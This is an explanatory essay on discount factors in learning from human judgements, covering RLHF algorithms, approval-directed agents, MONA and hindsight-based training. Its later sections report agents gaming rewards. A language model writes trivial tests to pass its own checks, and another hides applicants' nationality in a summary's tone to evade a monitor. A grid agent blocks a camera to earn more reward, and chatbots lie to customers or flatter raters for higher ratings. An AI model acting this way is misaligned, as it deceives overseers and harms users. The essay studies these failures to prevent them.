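If each clip contains one move and people compare partial returns, their choices contain no information about γ, because the partial return is just the immediate reward, which has a weight of 1 whatever γ is. In the earlier example, one route gives rewards of 4 and then 10, and the other gives 10 and then 0. Comparisons of single moves can reveal the differences between these rewards, but not which route the rater would take, since that depends on γ. Most language models learn from comparisons of this kind, with a whole answer as the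 single move.

Longer clips can reveal γ in principle. For example, three four-step clips could start at A and show the agent reaching G immediately, after one wasted step or after two, and then waiting. With γ = 0.9, their partial returns are 9, 8.1 and 7.29. The rater should prefer no delay to one wasted step 71.1% of the time, and one wasted step to two 69.2% of the time. The log odds of these preferences are 0.9 and 0.81, and dividing the second by the first gives γ.

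This is hard to measure in practice. A rater with γ = 0.99 who valued the goal at about 91 would give 71.1% and 70.9%. To tell the two raters apart, a researcher would need several thousand answers to each question from someone whose errors follow the formula exactly.

Learning from comparisons by partial return depends more generally on the rater's errors. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe option pays 0 and a gamble pays either −10 or a prize, with equal chances. A rater who never makes mistakes prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. The program can therefore learn the size of the prize only from how often the rater chooses the worse outcome.

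Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based choices do not have this weakness. With unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips, these choices determine which policies are optimal, even if the program does not know γ and the rater never makes a mistake. They may not determine γ itself. In the corridor, however, γ can be calculated from the regrets if each clip contains one move and the designer knows that only entering G is rewarded. If that reward is R, the regret of going left is Rγ(1 − γ) in A and R(1 − γ²) in B. Dividing the first by the second gives γ/(1 + γ), so regrets of 0.9 and 1.9 imply that γ = 0.9.

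If any move may have a reward, the same regrets also fit a task with rewards of 0, −0.9, 0 and −1.9 and any γ. The agent would act correctly in the corridor under either explanation, but its behaviour could differ if someone changed the layout, because only one explanation assigns value to the goal itself.

### When preferences amount to a discounted sum

Asking for a person's γ assumes that her preferences can be written as a discounted sum. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes a strong version of this idea from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. His reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) addresses this claim, and *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes a decision-theoretic approach to γ.

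Decision theory starts from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, which here assign probabilities to possible futures. A person's ranking of lotteries must meet four conditions:

- she can compare any two lotteries;
- if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z;
- if Y lies between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y;
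- mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers.

She then chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of a utility U, which is fixed except for its zero point and unit. U assigns one number to each whole future, but does not yet define rewards for single steps.

Rewards come from a further condition, that putting the same step in front of two futures never changes which she prefers. The utility of a future and the utility of that future after an extra step x then rank all lotteries in the same way, so they can differ only in zero point and unit:

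U(x, then the future) = r(x) + γ(x) × U(the future)

The shift in the zero point is the reward for the step, and the change of unit is the discount factor. The equation has the same form as the Bellman equation, except that γ may depend on the step and need not be below 1. γ is the same for every step only if the person discounts every kind of step equally. Someone who minds waiting while a robot stands idle, but not while it charges its battery, has more than one discount factor.

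*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some goals cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the state and the action. Suppose a trainer in the corridor would accept an agent that goes right in both cells or one that goes left in both, but not one that goes right in one cell and left in the other. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal in every cell, then both moves must have the highest action value in each cell, so the agents that mix directions are optimal too. Comparisons could show that the trainer dislikes mixing, but no such reward can express that preference.

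### People who do not discount exponentially

Multiplying by the same γ at every step is called exponential discounting. Knox and colleagues, citing a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, say that psychologists and economists have firmly established that people do not usually discount this way. Researchers have not settled on the best alternative, but a popular one is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k measures the person's impatience.

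A hyperbolic rater with k = 0.2 prefers a reward of 10 now to a reward of 12 in two steps, which is worth 12/1.4 ≈ 8.6. If both rewards are ten steps further away, they are worth about 3.33 and 3.53, so she prefers the larger one. Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal, because the extra delay multiplies both values by the same factor. The hyperbolic rater therefore violates the condition that putting the same steps in front of two futures leaves her preference unchanged.

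No single γ describes this rater. The first step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.83, but the eleventh multiplies it by 0.94. An agent using a γ inferred from short clips would therefore give distant goals too little weight. A program could instead approximate hyperbolic discounting by averaging values calculated with many discount factors. For k = 1, the average of γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/(1 + t). Knox and colleagues consider interpreting human comparisons a promising use for such methods.

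### Assuming the wrong γ

Most methods fix γ in advance instead of inferring it from comparisons. If the designer's γ differs from the rater's, the program still fits rewards to the choices, but the mismatch distorts those rewards. Suppose the true reward at G is 10 and a rater judges single moves in the corridor by regret with γ = 0.9, while the program assumes γ = 0.5 and a reward only at G. Under the program's assumptions, the regret of 0.9 for going left from A implies a reward of 3.6, while the regret of 1.9 for going left from B implies about 2.5, so no single reward fits both answers.

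Underestimating the reward at G is harmless in the corridor, since the agent goes right for any positive reward there. In a task where a small reward nearby competes with a larger one far away, underestimating the distant reward could change the best policy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) address wrong assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a reward function from observed behaviour instead of comparisons.

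Knox and colleagues suspect that a program should use the rater's own γ both to infer the reward and to train the agent. But nobody can observe that γ, and given how people discount, the researchers are sceptical of fixing a value below 1 when inferring the reward. They call this advice speculative and mostly use γ = 1 themselves. Hejna and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes a known γ, which they say would be difficult to communicate in practice. They leave relaxing this assumption to future work. Six years earlier, Christiano and colleagues had mentioned inferring a person's discount function as a reasonable choice.

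## Which discount factor do language models trained on human judgements use?

Language models trained on human judgements almost always use a discount factor of 1. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely try other values. With live trainers, agents wandered about collecting praise when γ was 1. A language model has less opportunity to do this because the reward model usually scores each answer only once, when it is finished.

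### Writing an answer, token by token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Yang and colleagues describe the process as an MDP:

- the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far;
- the action is the next token, which in the Llama 3 models comes from a vocabulary of about 128,000;
- the transition adds that token to the text, with no element of chance;
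- the reward is 0 until the answer is complete, when a reward model fitted to people's comparisons gives it a score;
- the episode ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

The policy is the language model, and the only randomness is in its choice of tokens. Those choices also determine how long the episode lasts, so if the return depends on length for any reason, training will push the model towards longer or shorter answers.

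Alternatively, the designer can treat the whole answer as one action. The state is then the prompt, the episode lasts one step and the return is the score. No reward comes later, so γ has no effect.

With γ = 1 and a single final score R, treating each token as an action leads to the same update as treating the whole answer as one action. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. A policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each term in this sum by the return from that token on. Every return equals R, so these products add up to the update for the whole answer. With γ = 0.999, the first token of a 1,000-token answer would get only 37% as much credit as the last, although the score applies equally to both.

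Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that γ is usually set to 1 because this helps the algorithm treat every token as part of the same action. The usual mathematical reason for discounting, to keep the return finite, also doesn't apply, because the length limit guarantees that every episode ends.

### What the value function predicts

Many early systems of this kind used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a value function alongside the policy. The value function is usually another copy of the language model, adapted to produce a number for each token. With γ = 1 and no reward before the end, that number is the expected final score given the text so far.

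In Lambert's example, an answer receives a score of 0.73, and the value function's predictions at six successive points are 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73. If we treat each point as one token, the temporal-difference errors are the changes in the prediction: 0.10, 0.07, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02, followed by 0 when the score arrives. The first token raised the expected score by 0.10.

PPO usually combines these errors by a method called Generalized Advantage Estimation:

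advantage of token t = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, a number from 0 to 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the value function. For the first token in the illustration, it has the following effect:

| λ | Estimated advantage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.28 |

With λ = 1, the estimate is the actual score minus the first prediction, 0.73 − 0.45. It includes the effect of the random choice of every later token, so it varies a lot from one answer to the next. With λ = 0, it depends only on two predictions, which may be wrong. Lambert gives λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models.

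Although λ and γ are multiplied together in the formula, changing γ changes which answers are best, while λ affects only the quality of the advantage estimate. If the value function were exact, every λ would give the same advantage on average. But λ can still limit how strongly a later prediction error directly affects an earlier token's advantage. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, an error 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.6%. For an early token to be penalised for a problem that surfaces much later, the value estimate has to drop before the problem surfaces.

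### A penalty on every token

The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's judgements, and a language model that strays far from its starting point may find answers that score well but are bad. Designers therefore often penalise it for drifting away from a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training. In PPO, this usually adds a reward to each token:

reward for drift = −β × log(probability now / probability in the starting model)

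β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05 and a token's probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, the penalty is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. A token that has become less likely brings a small bonus, but the expected penalty over the model's own choices is never negative. The value function now predicts the final score minus the penalties still to come.

With γ = 1, the penalties on the tokens add up to the penalty on the whole answer, because the logarithms of the token probabilities add up to the logarithm of the answer's probability. The total is therefore the same whether the program penalises drift at each token or once at the end. With γ = 0.999, the penalty for the same drift would count only 37% as much at the thousandth token as at the first.

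### A group average instead of a value function

Training a second large model is expensive, and Lambert notes that researchers have not settled on the best way to learn a value function from a language model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without one. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program compares each score with the group's average:

advantage of an answer = (its score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

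If four answers score 3, 5, 5 and 7, their differences from the average are −2, 0, 0 and +2. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so training encourages a mistaken sentence in the best answer along with the rest of it. The group average estimates only the value of the prompt, whereas PPO's value function also estimates the value of every partly written answer. GRPO usually applies the drift penalty separately, so the penalty is not part of the return.

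Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences count for more. In a group of two, scores of 5.00 and 5.01 give almost the same advantages as scores of 3 and 7. That may be undesirable when a reward model produces the scores, since a difference of 0.01 could be noise.

The standard version of GRPO also averages the update over the tokens of each answer, which affects answer length even though γ is 1. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Each token gets a share of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so training discourages each token of the long answer less. Lambert describes two ways to remove this difference, either averaging over all the tokens in the batch or dividing every answer's total by the same fixed length.

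### What γ = 0.999 would do

The discount applies at every token, so even a factor of 0.999 multiplies the final score by 0.819 after 200 tokens and by 0.368 after 1,000.

| Score from the reward model | Discounted, 200 tokens | Discounted, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | +8.19 | +3.68 |
| +5 | +4.09 | +1.84 |
| −10 | −8.19 | −3.68 |

Yang and colleagues point out that discounting creates an implicit preference for shorter outputs. This holds when scores are positive. After discounting, a long answer that scores 10 can be worth less than a short one that scores 5, in which case the model would learn to write the short answer even if raters clearly preferred the long one. When scores are negative, the preference is reversed, because discounting reduces the penalty more for longer answers.

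The corridor shows the same reversal. If entering G gave −10 instead of 10, with γ = 0.9, going straight there from A would give a return of −9, and bumping into the wall first would give −8.1, so the best policy would be never to enter G. A language model cannot postpone its score forever, because it reaches the length limit, and Lambert recommends a penalty for overly long answers.

Raters read two answers and choose one. If they dislike padding, the reward model can learn this from their choices. Discounting would add a second judgement about length that no rater made.

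A discount factor below 1 would also make the effect of an answer's length depend on the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose the designer adds 20 to every score. With γ = 1, the best policy stays the same, because every answer gains the same 20 points. With γ = 0.999, an answer that scored −10 would now score +10, and making it longer would lower its value instead of raising it. Some training programs shift the scores so that they average zero, which guarantees that some answers score above zero and others below.

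### Discounting when a program checks the answer

These objections are weaker when a program checks an answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Zero then means the answer is wrong, and discounting leaves a wrong answer at 0 however long it is. The recent experiments with γ below 1 use rewards of this kind, not human judgements.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, wanted models to solve mathematical problems with less written reasoning. Their reward for an answer with K reasoning tokens is

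γᴷ × correctness + reward for correct formatting

For a finite set of policies and γ close enough to 1, the best discounted policy has the highest chance of success and, among policies with that chance, the shortest successful answers on average. How close γ must be depends on the task. Suppose one policy solves 90% of problems with 300 reasoning tokens and another solves 80% with 100. At γ = 0.9999, their values are 0.873 and 0.792, so the more accurate policy is better. At γ = 0.999, they are 0.667 and 0.724, so the faster one is better. The order changes at about γ = 0.9994.

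In the experiments, Ayoub and colleagues trained models with GRPO, with and without discounting. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder ones:

| Test and model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
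| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |

Answers became 13 to 22% shorter with almost no change in accuracy. On four other sets of problems, two larger models wrote answers 14 to 43% shorter. Their accuracy rose on three of the sets and fell on the fourth, by 1.2 percentage points for one model and 0.4 for the other.

The accuracies are equal partly because of how the researchers chose γ. Among the discounted runs that matched or beat the undiscounted run's accuracy in training, they selected the one with the shortest answers. They also had discounted models generate more answers in training where necessary, so that both kinds of model learned from a similar number of tokens. A separate test with another model confirmed that too low a γ reduces accuracy.

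Discounting the entire response, instead of just the reasoning, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. A human rater might have accepted an answer without the tags, but not one with the wrong number.

### Discounting by the turn

A step can also be a whole reply in a longer exchange. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of environments for training language models on tasks that take several replies. In one, the model must find a hidden number between 1 and 50, and after each guess the environment indicates whether the number is higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time.

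Liu and colleagues trained a small model on this game with several discount factors, applying γ once per guess. Lower values of γ led to fewer guesses, approaching 5.6, the base-2 logarithm of 50, which they treat as the optimum. A perfect binary search needs at most six guesses and averages about 4.9. In their sample games, the model trained with γ = 0.9 used binary search, while the one trained with γ = 0.999 repeated an earlier guess and used up its ten attempts.

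With γ = 0.9, a win on the sixth guess is worth 0.59 and a win on the tenth 0.39, so the incentive to be quick is strong. With γ = 0.999, the values are 0.995 and 0.991, so discounting hardly matters over ten guesses. Applied per token, however, a γ of 0.999 would cut the value of a 1,000-token answer by almost two thirds, and a γ of 0.9 would nearly erase the reward after a hundred tokens.

GRPO can handle a multi-turn game by treating the whole exchange as one action, but this fixes γ at 1. According to Liu and colleagues, designers who use it this way adjust the maximum number of turns, rather than γ, to make the model efficient. Their method treats each reply as a separate action and calculates its discounted return. It then normalises the returns across the whole batch, so it needs neither a value function nor several attempts from every point in the game.

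The designer of the guessing game knows that fewer guesses are better. A preference for fewer turns is harder to justify in a conversation, where the user may want to explore a subject or need several replies to explain a problem.

### When a user reacts to an earlier reply

In standard training on human judgements, the prompt is fixed and the answer does not affect the next prompt. In a conversation, the user reads each reply and responds to it. If each reply is an action, the user's next message becomes part of the next state, so the transition is no longer certain. The message may also contain feedback.

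A user's feedback may be about an earlier reply. Suppose a user asks for a program, the model writes one with a bug, and the user asks how it works. The model explains it correctly. The user then runs the program and writes, "It crashes," which is feedback on the code rather than the explanation.

If the designer counts the complaint as a reward of −1 for the latest reply, a myopic learner (γ = 0) penalises only the explanation. With γ = 0.9 per turn, the explanation has a return of −1 and the code −0.9, so the explanation is penalised more, although the fault is in the code. With γ = 1, both have a return of −1. As with key presses that arrive one step late, no choice of γ assigns the signal to the right action alone.

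A delay density would not help much either, because the delay depends on when the user happens to run the program, not on reaction time. The content of the message is the best evidence about the target. A value function could also help if it learned to recognise faulty code, because its prediction would fall as soon as the model wrote the bug, before the user complained.

Adding up friendly reactions can create positive circuits. Suppose each "thanks" counts as 1 and γ is 0.9 per turn. A model that solves the problem in one reply and receives one "thanks" has a return of 1. If it spreads the solution over five replies and receives thanks for each, its return is about 4.1, or 5 if γ = 1. A single judgement of the whole conversation avoids this incentive but does not show which reply helped.

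A reaction can also reflect the user's own part in the conversation. Liu and colleagues tested customer-service tasks in which language models played both the customer and the assistant. A weak assistant with a strong customer completed 44.3% of the tasks, a strong assistant with a weak customer completed 41.7%, and a strong assistant with a strong customer completed 61.7%. Real customers may behave differently, but if training treats every failed conversation as a judgement of the model's replies, it will sometimes penalise the model for the customer's mistakes.

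## Should the agent or the person look ahead?

By choosing γ, the designer of an agent trained on human judgements decides whether the agent or the person predicts the consequences of actions. With γ near 1, the person can judge single steps or final outcomes, and the agent works out which actions lead to the highest total reward. With γ = 0, the agent only compares the judgements of the actions it can take now, so the person has to judge each action by where it leads.

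Both designs can produce the same behaviour in the corridor. If the person rewards only entering G, an agent with γ = 0.9 works out that going right is best in both cells. If she instead gives action values as rewards, such as 9 for right and 8.1 for left in A, a myopic agent makes the same moves. This agent's choices depend only on how the rewards rank the actions within each cell, so it behaves optimally as long as that ranking matches the order of the Q* values.

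One wrong ranking in A is enough to stop the agent. If the person rates going left at 9.1 and going right at 9, the agent bumps against the wall forever and never reaches B, where her ratings are correct. In a corridor of 20 cells, a person who ranks each cell correctly 99% of the time has only an 82% chance of getting all of them right. Ranking is also harder further from the goal. At γ = 0.9, the values of going right and going left differ by 1.9 one move from the goal, but by only 0.26 when the goal is 20 moves away.

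A far-sighted agent is sensitive to different mistakes than a myopic one, because it adds up errors in the reward over time. At γ = 0.99, an accidental reward of 0.1 for each bump into the wall is enough to keep it in A. An error of 0.1 in one of the action values would not change what the myopic agent does in A.

### Approval as a stand-in for action value

Paul Christiano, who later led the work on learning from comparisons of short clips, proposed in 2014 that agents should choose actions by approval instead of pursuing goals. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly an overseer called Hugh would rate each action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

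This is close to TAMER's rule, which also uses γ = 0. But TAMER predicts the key presses of an actual trainer, whereas Arthur predicts a considered judgement that Hugh may never make. The imagined Hugh can use assistants or powerful computers and spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a moment.

Christiano advises Hugh to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. He also explains why labeling actions only as correct or incorrect may not be enough. Suppose Arthur estimates a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and thinks that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the better action and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Hugh could instead give 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for turning back and −100 for driving onto a bridge that collapses. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100)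 = −0.01, so Arthur turns back. The order of the ratings is enough when the agent knows them, but their size also matters when it has to guess them.

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits how good the decisions can be. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh considers good, even if Arthur could find better ones. Christiano accepts this limitation partly because he expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates carelessly, Christiano expects Arthur to behave carelessly too, instead of single-mindedly pursuing a wrong goal. Christiano was cautiously optimistic that such agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones, but listed their usefulness among his main concerns.

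### How MONA trains an agent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a similar idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) and tested it. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designer would not want. An early step may look harmless and serve only to make a later reward easier to get.

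MONA trains the agent to choose

action = argmaxₐ [ rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a) ]

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the discounted value of the next state in place of rᴬ, and the agent learns that value from the rewards that follow. Setting γ = 0 on ordinary reward removes this term without replacing it, which leaves the agent in cell A with no reason to prefer either move. In MONA, the overseer's forecast fills the gap:

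| Move | Immediate reward | Ideal approval | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| A, left | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| B, right | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B, left | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The sums are the optimal action values. Farquhar and colleagues prove in general that if the approval equals the discounted value of the next state under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy.

The overseer does not have to be that good. If the approval reflects the values of some expert's policy, the resulting agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. For example, an overseer who would toss a coin at every step in the corridor gives an approval of about 7.12 for going right from A and 5.83 for going left. The agent then always goes right and does better than the overseer would. But an overseer who would always go left gives every move an approval of 0, since she would never reach G. The agent still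 goes right from B, because that earns an immediate reward of 10. It has no preference in A, because the method improves on the overseer's policy by only one step of planning and this task needs two.

### The incentive to influence later judgements

A far-sighted agent can increase its return by changing how people judge it later. Suppose the agent has a third action in A, flattering the person. It takes one step, leaves the agent in A and makes her give 20 instead of 10 when the agent enters G. With γ = 0.9, flattering first returns 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, while going right immediately returns 9, so the agent learns to flatter.

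Under MONA, the larger reward at G comes too late to affect the choice in A. If the overseer sees flattery as a wasted step, she gives it an approval of 8.1, and the agent goes right. The agent would still learn to flatter if being flattered led her to give flattery an approval above 9.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect each action to the things it affects. An agent has a control incentive over something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these chains run through all later states and rewards, but in MONA they stop at the action's immediate result, its reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a later hack, but it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about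 the current action.

The proof covers only the incentives that training creates. In 2020, Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training because a model might learn to pursue longer-term aims anyway. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA cannot rule this out. A myopic agent can also start a hack by accident because the first step happens to have a high immediate reward.

### Three experiments

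Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards but differed in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In one environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better programs. Each method had ten training runs. The researchers had told the model that it was a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve,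 and they think this affected what it explored.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that the "correct" decision matched nationality in every case and matched whether income exceeded expenses in 70% of cases. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although its summaries almost never triggered a monitor that looked for mentions of it. The summaries conveyed nationality through their tone. A summary for a Welsh applicant, whom the data favoured, described her finances positively, while the summary for an otherwise identical English applicant stressed how little money she had left over. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, performance fell sharply for this model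 but not for the MONA model, which had scored about as well as possible without using nationality. Each method was run five times.

In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the nationality. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that a far-sighted learner can pass hidden information to its own next step, but it doesn't show that the monitor's penalty taught the learner to hide that information.

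The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. Each box in the hole earns a reward of 1, each step costs 0.01, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box for a second reward. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. The MONA agent's approval came from the value function of a policy that already behaved properly, so this test assumed an overseer who knew what the agent should do.

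The researchers also added noise to the approval. The noisier it was, the further the agent had to look ahead to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, the agent did well at some horizons without blocking the camera. An agent can therefore sometimes do well despite random errors in an overseer's forecasts, but the test does not cover overseers who consistently prefer the wrong kind of action.

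### Approval must not depend on what happens next

Letting an overseer see what an action leads to, in order to improve her forecasts, can bring back unwanted behaviour even when the agent optimises only a single step. Farquhar and colleagues found this in the loan environment. After the model wrote a summary, a frozen model used it to make the decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

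The reason is that an outcome-based approval includes later rewards in the immediate one. An overseer in the corridor who watches the rest of the episode and reports its discounted return gives the agent the same number that ordinary reinforcement learning would calculate. The agent's γ is 0, but the overseer has already applied a γ of 0.9 in the approval.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore distinguish several ways to construct approval, according to how much it depends on outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to predict whether the action would help her complete the task herself, but this is restrictive because she has to know a complete plan. They expect it will often be better for her to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. She could also consult a prediction market, in which people bet on the result. But traders might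 notice that a summary reveals nationality, predict a high score for that reason, and so lead her to approve a hack she doesn't understand.

MONA differs here from Christiano's essay, which lists hindsight among the resources Hugh, the overseer, could use. More information makes the overseer's prediction more accurate, but MONA's protection comes from rewarding only plans whose merits she can see in advance.

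### What it costs when the overseer cannot foresee a good plan

When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to top players, who understood only later how good it was. An overseer would probably not have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues use this example to explain that MONA agents will not learn strategies that people cannot understand, whether excellent or harmful. In Go this would be only a loss, because the rules define winning exactly. Giving up the excellent strategies to avoid the harmful ones is more attractive when the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want.

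A designer can compromise by letting the agent count rewards over the next few steps and relying on a person's approval to account for anything later. Rewards within the limit get full or nearly full weight and later ones get none, whereas a discount factor reduces the weight gradually. A longer limit usually allows higher returns and more elaborate hacks, but not always. In an example from the MONA paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the choice that seems better after two steps leads to a large loss on the third.

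The size of a step also matters, because an agent that can write an entire program in one step can also cheat in one step, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. MONA does not prevent this. The overseer has to be able to judge each step, so stronger agents may need shorter ones. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

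Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested what happens when a program has to learn the approval. The program learned to estimate the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two. The results below are for agents with neural-network policies, and the last column shows the best run with learned approval:

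| Behaviour | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns come from data that the original researchers released, so they are not an independent replication. The learned approval prevented hacking, but the agent also rarely did its task, and an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little chance to cheat. Heath acknowledges this. The pilot runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or started to hack.

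### When people judge too early

Standard training on human judgements puts raters in a similar position to MONA's overseer. A rater scores an answer before anyone has acted on it. Although γ is 1, the episode ends with the answer's last token, so later consequences can affect the score only through the rater's forecast of them.

Two papers argue that these forecasts are poor. *Position* (2026) claims that preference labels from a single session favour agreement and validation, even when people would be better off with disagreement or some discomfort. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people have trouble evaluating options before they experience the effects, and argues for methods that account for how people's judgements change over time.

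Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the problem with chatbots that advise customers. They distinguish two ways of estimating how much a conversation will benefit a user:

- the foresight value is the expected benefit according to what the user believes after the conversation;
- the hindsight value is the expected benefit according to a model of the world that the conversation has not influenced.

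Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of those on sale has it. The researchers score buying an unsuitable product as −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product as 1. A chatbot falsely tells her that the cheapest television has 8K resolution, and she is 90% sure it is true. Buying it then has a foresight value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but a hindsight value of −1. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0. If she rates the conversation immediately, she will rate the lie higher than the truth, so training on her rating teaches the chatbot to lie.

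Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) changes when the judgement takes place:

1. A real or simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television meets her requirement.
3. An evaluator judges the conversation with knowledge of that outcome.
4. The chatbot learns from this judgement by one of the usual methods.

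With immediate judgements, satisfaction rose during training while the actual benefit to customers fell below zero. With simulated outcomes, both rose.

### The user study

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to try two versions of a chatbot, one trained on immediate judgements and the other on judgements made after simulated outcomes. Each participant had a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and could keep or return it. Afterwards, everyone rated the chatbot again.

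| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Later rating | Benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgements after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so they gave little sign of which chatbot was better for customers. The differences in later rating, benefit and regret were all statistically significant (p < 0.001).

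The study is good evidence that people can be satisfied with advice that harms them, and that training with simulated outcomes can reduce the harm. It is weaker evidence about learning from people, because a language model supplied the judgements used to train both chatbots. The purchases were also imaginary, and each requirement was easy to check once the product arrived. With medical or career advice, the outcome may take years to appear, and people may disagree about whether it was good.

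### Foresight or hindsight?

RLHS depends on showing outcomes to the overseer, but Farquhar and colleagues, who designed MONA, warn against this. Responding directly to RLHS, they regard the problem it addresses, telling users what they want to hear, as a single-step hack, which MONA cannot solve. But they say that hindsight can bring back multi-step hacks, and argue that it is safer to keep judging by foresight and deal with single-step hacks by other methods, such as helping overseers tell good behaviour from bad.

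The experiments are consistent with each other because they had different flaws. In the shop, the outcome measure was sound but customers forecast outcomes badly, so showing them the outcome corrected their judgement. In the loan task, the outcome measure rewarded using nationality, so basing approval on outcomes taught the model to use it.

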